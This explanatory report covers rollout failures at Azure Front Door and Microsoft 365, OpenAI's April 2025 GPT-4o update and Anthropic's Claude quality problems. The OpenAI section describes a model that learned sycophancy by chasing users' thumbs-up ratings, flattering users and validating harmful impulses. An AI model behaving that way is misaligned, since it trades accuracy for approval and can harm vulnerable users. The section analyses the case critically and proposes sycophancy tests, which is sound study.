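After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare set out to release configuration changes gradually. Microsoft was already doing this on 29 October 2025, when a change that had passed every stage of its rollout crashed Azure Front Door worldwide. In November 2026 Microsoft 365 failed because of a fix that had also gone out in stages and then run everywhere for more than three months.

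### Three speeds at Azure Front Door

Azure Front Door relays traffic between websites and their visitors, as Cloudflare does, from more than 200 locations called edge sites. Many of Microsoft's own services also depend on it. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe three kinds of change. New program code takes two to three weeks to reach every site. Shared security data, such as patterns of known attacks, goes out daily in stages, with a soak time of more than 12 hours. Customers' own settings, such as a new firewall rule, took only 5 to 10 minutes, which Microsoft calls normal for the industry.

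A protection system called ConfigShield rolled out even these fast changes in stages. It sent each one to a few sites, checked for errors and delays, waited about a minute and moved on to a larger group. When a rollout finished, the system saved the result as the last known good configuration for automatic rollbacks.

Nobody bypassed ConfigShield on 29 October, unlike earlier that month. In early October it blocked some faulty customer data, but engineers bypassed it while clearing out the stuck data by hand. The resulting outage on 9 October mainly affected Europe (about 6%) and Africa (about 16%).

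### A crash five minutes after the change

Azure Front Door has a *control plane*, which translates customers' settings into an internal format, and a *data plane*, the edge servers that use the translated settings to handle traffic. Microsoft's final review of the outage, reposted by a customer and copied in Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025), traces the failure to a particular sequence of customer changes that passed through two versions of the control plane. The changes were valid, but the two versions together produced data that the edge servers could not handle safely. Microsoft had not tested every feature across different versions.

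This corrects Microsoft's earlier explanation, quoted by InfoQ (2025), that an "inadvertent tenant configuration change" was to blame, which sounds as if somebody had entered a wrong setting. A customer could not have known that its settings were dangerous.

The gradual release of code may have contributed, because when a new control plane takes weeks to reach every site, a customer has time to make one change under the old version and another under the new one. Microsoft does not say whether the two versions became involved this way.

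| Time (UTC) | Event on 29 October 2025 |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | A customer's change produces the incompatible data |
| 15:36 | The data reaches the first, pre-production stage, which looks healthy |
| 15:39 | Most edge sites have the data |
| 15:41 | Crashes begin in pre-production, and customers start to lose service |
| 15:43 | ConfigShield blocks all further changes |
| 15:45 | Crashes have reached edge sites worldwide |
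| 15:48 | Engineers begin to investigate |

The health checks passed because the servers were healthy when ConfigShield checked them. Each edge server has a master process, which loads new configurations, and several worker processes, which handle visitors' traffic. When a new configuration arrives, the workers use it for new requests and finish older requests with the old one. The server then reports success. The master process clears the old configuration from memory only after that, as a background task.

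To do this safely, the master process keeps a *reference count*, a record of how many parts of the program are still using a piece of memory. It may free the memory when the count reaches zero. If the count is wrong, a program can free memory that is still in use, and then crash. Tiwari and colleagues found a latent defect in this counting but do not explain exactly how the count went wrong. The incompatible data triggered the defect about five minutes after the change. By then, the early stages had reported success and the rollout had moved on.

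The pre-production servers crashed first, as canaries are meant to, but by then most of the fleet already had the same data. Waiting a few more minutes at the pre-production stage would have been enough to stop the rollout.

### The last known good copy

Because the rollout had apparently succeeded, ConfigShield also saved the faulty configuration as the last known good one. An automatic rollback would have reinstalled the data that had crashed the servers.

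Engineers began removing the problematic settings from the latest copy by hand at 17:10 and started sending out the edited version at 17:40. Microsoft had older copies but chose not to use them, saying only that it wanted to keep the system stable. Restoring an older copy would presumably also have undone any valid customer changes made since. Microsoft has since built a tool that restores any earlier copy with one click, which suggests that doing so in October was harder than it should have been.

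The longest delay came after the edited copy was available at every site, at 17:50. The master process's crash had also stopped the workers, so each server had to reload hundreds of thousands of customers' configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft also had to return traffic gradually to avoid overloading the first sites to recover. Customers regained full service at 00:05 UTC, nearly eight and a half hours after the crashes began.

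Microsoft's portal for managing Azure switched away from Front Door at 17:26, but some services inside it, including its marketplace, had no alternative route. Customers also had trouble opening support cases online and by phone.

### Slower changes and a "Food Taster"

Microsoft fixed both defects and then made the edge servers finish all processing, including clean-up, before reporting success. Tiwari and colleagues say that any problem of this kind should now appear within ten seconds at every stage. This is better than only waiting longer, because nobody has to guess how long a background task may take.

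Microsoft also announced a component called Food Taster for January 2026, a separate process on each server that handles no visitors' traffic and loads every new configuration first. If it crashes, the master and worker processes never receive the file. Because Food Taster runs on the production machine, it avoids some of the differences between a test environment and the real service. But it still needs to do everything the working processes do with a file. If it loaded new configurations but never cleared old ones, it would have let the October data through.

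These precautions slowed changes. Microsoft blocked customers from changing their settings until 5 November, and afterwards a change took about 45 minutes to reach every site, which is a long time for a customer who needs a new firewall rule during an attack. Microsoft planned to shorten the delay to about 15 minutes in January 2026, once Food Taster was in place.

Microsoft also moved some of its most important services to a separate set of Front Door servers that runs on day-old configuration, so faults have a day to appear elsewhere first.

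### More rollouts with unreliable health checks

On 2 February 2026 Microsoft ran an automated policy that blocked public access to storage accounts. Because of out-of-date information, the policy also blocked access to accounts that virtual machines need to start and add capacity. Microsoft applied the policy region by region, according to its *Azure status history* (2026), but a defect in the health assessment let it spread quickly across many regions.

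A similar problem arose on 30 September 2026, during an update to the gateways that connect companies' private networks to Azure. These gateways run in redundant pairs, and Microsoft updates one member of a pair before the other. Microsoft reported that its health check counted a gateway as healthy after it restarted but before it had recovered its routing information. The update then moved on to the second gateway, and some customers lost their connection. After about 30 minutes, the gateways fell back to last known good copies stored on the machines, which worked because the fault had not affected them. Microsoft expects to finish improving the health check in March 2027.

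In all of these incidents Microsoft used staged rollouts and health checks, but the checks missed the condition that led to the failure. In November 2026, even perfect health checks would have found nothing wrong with the servers during the rollout.

### Microsoft 365: a fix from July

Microsoft 365 is a set of online office services, including Exchange Online for email and calendars and Teams for chats and meetings. From 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 to 16:10 the next day, people around the world could not open their Exchange mailboxes or had trouble with services that depend on them. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported cancelled operations at British hospitals, disrupted court systems in Singapore, and an Anderson Economic Group estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

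Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, counted more than 7.7 million user reports on the website Downdetector over 60 hours. Hourly reports stayed at or above a fifth of their peak for about 20 hours, roughly twice as long as in any other large outage of the past year. These reports are a better measure of how long the outage lasted than of how many people it affected.

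Microsoft first said that an "earlier network capacity upgrade" had introduced the problem and a recent network change had exposed it. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026), drawing on the company's notices to administrators, similarly reported that routine network maintenance had changed traffic routes and exposed an old bug. Later reviews still attributed the outage to an old bug but changed most of the other details. Microsoft's final review, *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that accept connections for Exchange Online. The defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online uses, not ordinary Windows computers.

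The defect came from a fix Microsoft had written for these gateways. Charles Lamanna, the executive vice president responsible for the service, said the fix began rolling out in July, went through the company's safe deployment process over several weeks, and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

CrowdStrike's sensor and Google's Service Control also had latent defects, but those did no harm until each company sent out new data. Microsoft's gateways needed only a certain amount and pattern of traffic to fail. The faulty update had reached everyone long before it did any harm, so Microsoft had no bad release to stop on 12 November.

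### Lock contention

Programs often run several tasks at once on different processor cores. If two tasks change the same data at the same moment, they can corrupt it. Programmers prevent this with a *lock*, which only one task can hold at a time. *Lock contention* occurs when many tasks have to wait for the same lock.

Suppose each new connection to a server must hold one lock for a tenth of a millisecond. The server can then accept at most 10,000 connections a second, however many cores it has. At 9,000 a second it keeps up. At 11,000 the queue grows by 1,000 every second, and after a minute 60,000 connections are waiting, all of them using memory. A defect like this can therefore go unnoticed at the usual load and appear when the load rises only slightly.

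More cores can make the problem worse, because more tasks compete for the lock and the processor spends more time passing the lock between cores. Microsoft's load tests concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores and used different traffic. A small machine may run out of processing power before a long queue forms for the lock, so tests on it can look normal. On the newer gateways, the waiting work used up processor time and memory until the servers stopped responding.

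The rollout presumably included those newer machines, but their traffic in July and August was apparently too light to trigger the defect. Load tests on the largest machines, with peak traffic and some of the gateways switched off, would have been much more likely to trigger it.

### Three ordinary conditions

Microsoft lists three conditions that together exposed the defect, and considers all three normal, even in combination.

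The first was a shift in Teams traffic. Microsoft has two independent gateway systems so that most services can switch if one has trouble. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams connections to time out, and Teams automatically switched to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reported from the final review. The switch increased that gateway's traffic and changed the traffic pattern, but the gateway kept working for another 15 hours.

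Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. On 16 November Lamanna attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day. The final review four days later describes it as planned maintenance, and IBTimes UK reported that the servers were out while Microsoft installed the latest version of the service. Gradual updates usually take servers out of use in batches, so a routine rollout seems to have helped expose a defect that an earlier rollout had introduced.

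North American traffic then approached its daily peak. At 16:20 UTC the main outage began.

### How redirected traffic spread the failure

When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic system sends its users to other servers, which normally hides the fault from them. In November, this gave the remaining servers more of the load that had disabled the first ones. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna calling the result "a cascading failure from server to server".

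If 100 identical servers share traffic equally and 14 go out of service, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more than before. If ten of those fail, each of the remaining 76 carries about 32% more than its original share. When only 20 are left, each would have to carry five times its original share. A healthy server might handle the first increase, but each failure makes the next one more likely, and the defect made these servers fail sooner than they should have.

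More than 80% of the servers became unresponsive in less than two hours, but accounts differ on which servers this figure covers. Lamanna's statement referred to the company's fleet, and most early reports took the figure to mean all servers behind the gateway. Gulf News' *Hidden defect left over 80% of affected gateway servers unresponsive* applied it to the affected gateway servers. Reports on the final review, including those of IBTimes UK and El Cronista (2026), limit it to North America. This is the safest reading because it comes from the latest review and fits an outage that began at the North American peak. It does not rule out failures in other regions.

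Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units, grouped by region, to keep a failure small, according to NDTV Profit. Lamanna said that a "separate issue" stopped these partitions from containing the outage, but he did not describe it. According to the final review, once North America had no capacity left, the traffic system sent its users to other regions and overloaded those too. All the units ran the same faulty code, so a surge of redirected traffic could disable each new group. Partitions protect a region from a crash in another only if they also limit how much redirected traffic it must accept.

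Microsoft had seen something similar in February. When its engineers reopened the storage accounts, the delayed work resumed all at once and overwhelmed an identity service in the East US region. Programs kept retrying their failed requests, and the routing system sent those retries to West US, which became overloaded too. Engineers added servers twice, but this did not help. They had to remove all traffic, let the servers recover and then bring the traffic back slowly. Microsoft planned to improve the separation between regions for the identity service by July 2026, but that service was a different system from the Exchange gateway.

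Health checks can add to such a cascade. On 29 September 2026, a service that Azure's AI products in Sweden needed ran out of network connections to a healthy database. An automatic check restarted the parts of the service that could not connect, and each restart left fewer copies to handle the traffic. Service began to recover only when engineers changed the check to stop requiring a database connection.

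### Why engineers could not simply roll back

Microsoft did not conclude until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, that the problem was the number of unavailable servers and not a spike in traffic, El Cronista reported. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, described the response in a memo as a "fog of war". Staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and the diagnostic data was in several systems.

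The age of the fix was another obstacle, because by November every gateway had the July change. Engineers had no unchanged servers to compare with, and the previous version also contained the defect. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that the usual rollback tools and feature flags were "unable to quickly revert the change". He did not explain why, but going back to the early July software would probably also have removed months of other improvements and security fixes.

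Engineers instead wrote an update that restored only the connection-handling code to its earlier state. To install it, they had to take each server out of service, restart it from its failed state, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. They did this for large blocks of servers at a time, sometimes more than half a region, so the repair went out in much bigger steps than Microsoft would normally use for a new release.

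By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began, Microsoft had reversed the July change on part of the gateway. Servers that returned to service too early had received so many waiting requests that they failed again, so Microsoft limited the traffic to them and increased it gradually. The active disruption ended at 16:10 that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft monitored the email backlog until the early hours of 14 November.

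Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered sooner than Exchange Online because they could switch to the other gateway and it could not. Microsoft eventually delivered all queued business messages, but some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) therefore slightly overstated the recovery when it reported that no email was lost.

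Microsoft plans to create smaller failure zones, divide the gateway's capacity more strictly, and change how Teams switches between gateways. It also wants servers to reject excess requests before they become overloaded. These measures could limit how far the next latent defect spreads, though they would not necessarily find it.

Microsoft has also set a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour. Separately, Jason Henderson, who runs the core engineering group for Microsoft 365, wants urgent security fixes to reach all servers safely within an hour of detection. In a recent incident, one urgent fix took five to six days. Henderson's goal would expose customers to attackers for less time, but Microsoft would have far less time to watch each stage than it had with the July fix.

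## OpenAI, April 2025: a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised its users absurdly. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two reports on the update. An ordinary health check doesn't detect this kind of fault, because a faulty language model usually keeps responding as fluently and confidently as before, whereas Microsoft's gateways stopped responding when they failed.

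### A new model under the same name

CrowdStrike's sensor is on the customer's disk and has a version number the customer can look up. A hosted language model runs only on the supplier's servers, so when the supplier replaces it, a user's next message goes to the new model.

Users may not be able to tell that a model has changed. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year, all under the same name. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that users tended to prefer the latest version but that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. The note of 25 April 2025 mentioned better memory and problem-solving, along with "subtle changes" to the way the model responded.

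### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model seeks the user's approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* traces the problem to models that exploit quirks in the people who rate their answers, making the answers look better without being better. Flattery is the most obvious form of sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its second report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the April version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

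Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, cited a Reddit user who had described a joke business selling excrement on a stick. GPT-4o called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and praised the user's instincts on safety and marketing. The user said it also recommended investing $30,000.

### A second reward for the model to chase

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by training it further, first on examples of good answers and then with *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

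The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down often means the answer had a real mistake, but people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can either criticise it or praise it. With invented scores, the total reward depends on how much the thumbs count:

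| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 40% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Warm praise | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Training favours criticism at a weight of 40% and praise at 50%. A small change in the weights can reverse the result, so several adjustments that each look harmless can reverse it together. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that the new signal, changes to memory and fresher training data, which had each looked beneficial alone, might all have contributed when combined. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

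OpenAI had probably trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before this update, since its first report describes them as a normal part of training. The change may have been in the form of the signal or its weight. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed never to have trained on the ratings before, after collecting them for years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) likewise report that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

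### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on others that tested its personality. The results of these *offline evaluations* were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

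OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions this way, and that one known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion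 never became a formal test result.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A test could have given OpenAI's testers a measurement to support their complaint. Without one, OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the testers' unease, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. Willison thought that putting the results ahead of the testers' judgment was the biggest mistake. That is easier to say in hindsight, because OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine.

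### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman announces it |
| Sunday 27 April | Altman calls the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and OpenAI changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins the rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

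Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that complaints began almost immediately. The news site The Decoder's article about the release already quoted Altman admitting that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) includes his fuller admission from Sunday, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives the order in which users got the earlier version back.

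OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring the update, but by then everyone had it. The two days of monitoring were of little use because no group of users was still waiting to receive the update.

OpenAI first changed the *system prompt*, the written instructions that the supplier places before every conversation. This is a content update because it leaves the model itself unchanged. Willison compared leaked copies from before and after the change. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem. The new wording reduced the flattery while the company prepared the rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

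According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March known as GG. GG was also somewhat sycophantic, and Altman had complained on Sunday about "the last couple of" updates. But it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. OpenAI knew about GG's fault and accepted it, whereas Microsoft's ConfigShield saved a dangerous configuration as its last known good copy because the health checks had passed.

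If OpenAI compared HH mainly with GG, the comparison would also have understated how far the model had drifted, because several updates can each be slightly more flattering than the last without any one looking alarming. Comparing each candidate with a much older version as well would make this drift easier to see.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of them died. These cases make it harder to treat sycophancy as merely annoying, though they do not measure the damage done by HH, which was in use for only a few days.

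### When the metric rewards the harm

A staged rollout can stop a bad change only if the harm worsens a metric that someone is monitoring. If CrowdStrike had sent its July 2024 file to a small first ring, the number of connected sensors there would have dropped. In OpenAI's A/B test, the harmful behavior, flattery, improved the metrics because users enjoyed it and returned more often. Even a rollout with ten rings would have passed HH at every ring if each used the same metrics.

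A larger test group would only have measured the same preference more precisely. A longer test might have helped, if people grow tired of praise. In its first report, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That is sensible, but the company cannot measure satisfaction by return visits, because a person who depends on a chatbot's approval also returns every day. When OpenAI studied its users with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Unhappy people may use it more, but either way heavy use is poor evidence that the product is doing them good.

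The A/B test also relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, then counted such ratings among the signs that the new version was better. A good result could therefore confirm that the training had worked without showing that the answers had improved.

A separate test for sycophancy avoids this. For example, testers could submit the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and count how often the model judges the plan more kindly when it is the user's. A bad result would have to be enough to block a release on its own. Otherwise, good engagement figures could outweigh it, as they outweighed the testers' judgment.

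OpenAI has not published figures showing that the average user disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that its "most vocal users" hated it. Most people may have continued to like it, and OpenAI might have kept it longer if a minority had not complained so loudly.

### New release rules

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. It would do this based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B test looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

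By late 2026 there was evidence that OpenAI had applied some of these rules. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automatic monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. GPT-5, which became the default model that August, was less validating than GPT-4o. After OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, research lead Michelle Pokras said the model had improved on sycophancy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. OpenAI therefore apparently measures sycophancy, but it is unclear from her remark whether a bad result would stop a release.

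OpenAI's record on announcements is weaker. It listed known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but listed none in its 2026 release notes for the Instant models, and its note for the May 2026 update doesn't mention sycophancy. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a question at two settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also reduced the time at a third setting by mistake. It first mentioned these changes in its release notes on 4 February, 25 days later, when it corrected the mistake. Users' preference for speed can mislead a supplier in the same way as their preference for praise, since they notice a delay more easily than a slightly worse answer.

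The release notes can't show whether testers' doubts have ever blocked an update, because a blocked update would not normally appear in them. The commercial pressure remains. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Pinned versions

Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the April update was available only in ChatGPT and had not reached OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. Many API customers had some protection against such updates anyway, because they can request a dated version, or *snapshot*, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The plain name gpt-4o is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a newer snapshot.

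Choosing a snapshot is a form of version pinning. OpenAI introduced it in 2023 because a new model that is better overall may be worse at some tasks. The company also promised not to make changes that affect a pinned model's output. A developer quoted this promise in the OpenAI forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. The promise covers the model but not the servers that run it, so a server fault could still spoil a pinned model's answers.

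Some API models have no dated version. In *Feature Request*, another forum thread, developers asked for a snapshot of gpt-5-chat-latest. One found that it suited their work better than GPT-5 but had no way to keep it from changing.

Pinning also only postpones a change. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It can act faster for safety or legal reasons. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, and recommended a GPT-6 model as the replacement. A customer who has stayed on GPT-4o since 2024 will then have to adapt to two years of changes at once. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models before switching, which is in effect a canary test.

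People who use ChatGPT directly have much less choice. Paying users can select some older models for a while, but not a dated snapshot. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although business customers could keep it inside their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On 11 March it removed GPT-5.1 and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Developers can use the GPT-5.1 snapshot until 1 April 2027.

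## Anthropic, 2025 and 2026: changes that made Claude worse without an outage

Anthropic's Claude models have twice given worse answers for reasons outside the models themselves. In August and September 2025, three server faults degraded some of Claude's answers. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, made it perform worse. Claude kept answering throughout both periods, as GPT-4o did when it flattered its users, and Anthropic took weeks each time to find the causes.

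*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the server faults, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 23 April 2026) covers the changes to Claude Code. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Claude models, from least to most capable.

| Fault or change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to September 2025 (fixed in stages from the 4th to the 18th) | Sonnet 4 |
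| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August to 4 September 2025, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

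### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers to give Sonnet 4 a window of one million tokens. From 5 August a routing error sent some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers, which answered them less well for reasons Anthropic does not explain.

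At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic over its servers, which accidentally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The error affected far fewer requests made through other companies' clouds, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

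Some users fared worse than these averages suggest because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that once a server has answered a user's first request, follow-up requests usually go to the same server. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 requests, and 0.8% of all requests, or 800, are misrouted. If each request were routed at random, about 550 users would have at least one misrouted, usually only one or two. If routing were perfectly sticky, eight users would get every answer from the wrong kind of server, and nobody else would be affected. The real routing was somewhere in between. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

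### Wrong tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one at random from the most likely ones. The other two faults of 2025 were in this step, on servers that use Google's TPU chips.

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

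The compiler fault did the reverse and could drop the most probable token. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. If the server drops "Paris" before choosing a token, it has to choose from the remaining 3%, and the answer is wrong even though the model computed the right probabilities.

In December 2024, Anthropic first saw its TPU servers drop the most probable token. The cause then was rounding. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates program code into instructions for the chip, had converted some later steps to 32-bit numbers to make them faster. Because of this difference in precision, the most probable token could differ between steps. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 it deployed a proper fix for the rounding and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer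 needed.

The workaround had also masked a second defect. To save time, the servers found the most likely tokens with an approximate search called *approximate top-k*. It was supposed to make mistakes only about unlikely tokens, but for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), it returned completely wrong results. This was a latent defect, like those at CrowdStrike and Google, but Anthropic triggered it by removing the workaround.

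The same prompt could work one time and fail the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault only on Haiku 3.5. It rolled back Opus 3 because users' reports were consistent with the fault, and Sonnet 4 as a precaution. Anthropic now uses an exact search, which is slightly less efficient.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code automatically. His criticism is fair, because a search for the largest numbers in a list has a known right answer. But whether this defect appeared depended on the batch size and on what the chip had done just before, so a unit test could easily have missed it. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth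 the trouble. Doing so makes every change harder to check, but it may also have limited the damage here, since both token faults affected only the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own service.

### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic can respond within minutes when a fault causes errors that engineers can count, but the faults of 2025 caused no such errors. On 27 November 2026, it posted a first notice about failing requests at 10:34 UTC and announced a fix at 10:40, according to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The notice doesn't include the time the errors began.

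Anthropic sent changes to small canary groups first and ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, but none of these showed the decline that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a stray word but then finishes the program correctly, it still passes a benchmark that scores only the finished program. Evaluation scores also varied by chance, which made a small real drop hard to see.

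Users' complaints were a better signal, but people complain about language models all the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, which OpenAI denied. In early August 2025, the reports about Claude looked like the usual variation in complaints. Later that month, three faults were causing different symptoms on different models, while many people saw nothing wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change.

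Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the bad answers they were trying to reproduce. Loosening those rules would give up a lot of privacy for faster debugging, and finding the routing error probably didn't require it. A count of short requests arriving at long-context servers would have revealed that error without anyone reading users' conversations.

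Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy. These measures concern the servers, but the next group of faults occurred elsewhere.

### A default that most users kept

Claude Code reads and edits files on a developer's computer and runs commands there, using a Claude model to choose each step. A program like this is called a *harness*, and it controls what text the model receives and which settings it runs with. Anthropic's ClaudeDevs account, quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*, said the 2026 faults were in the harness. Anthropic also offers this harness as a toolkit for building agents and uses it in another product, Cowork. The three faults did not affect developers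 who sent requests directly through the API.

The *effort* setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Claude Code's default for Opus 4.6 was high, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks.

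Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that users had seen a dialog about the lower default and could choose a higher setting. He called the new level a "sweet spot" for most of them. One user replied that he had not known about the change until the quality "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic then added notices at startup and an easier way to choose the setting, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the higher default, calling the March decision "the wrong tradeoff".

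### Forgetting after a break

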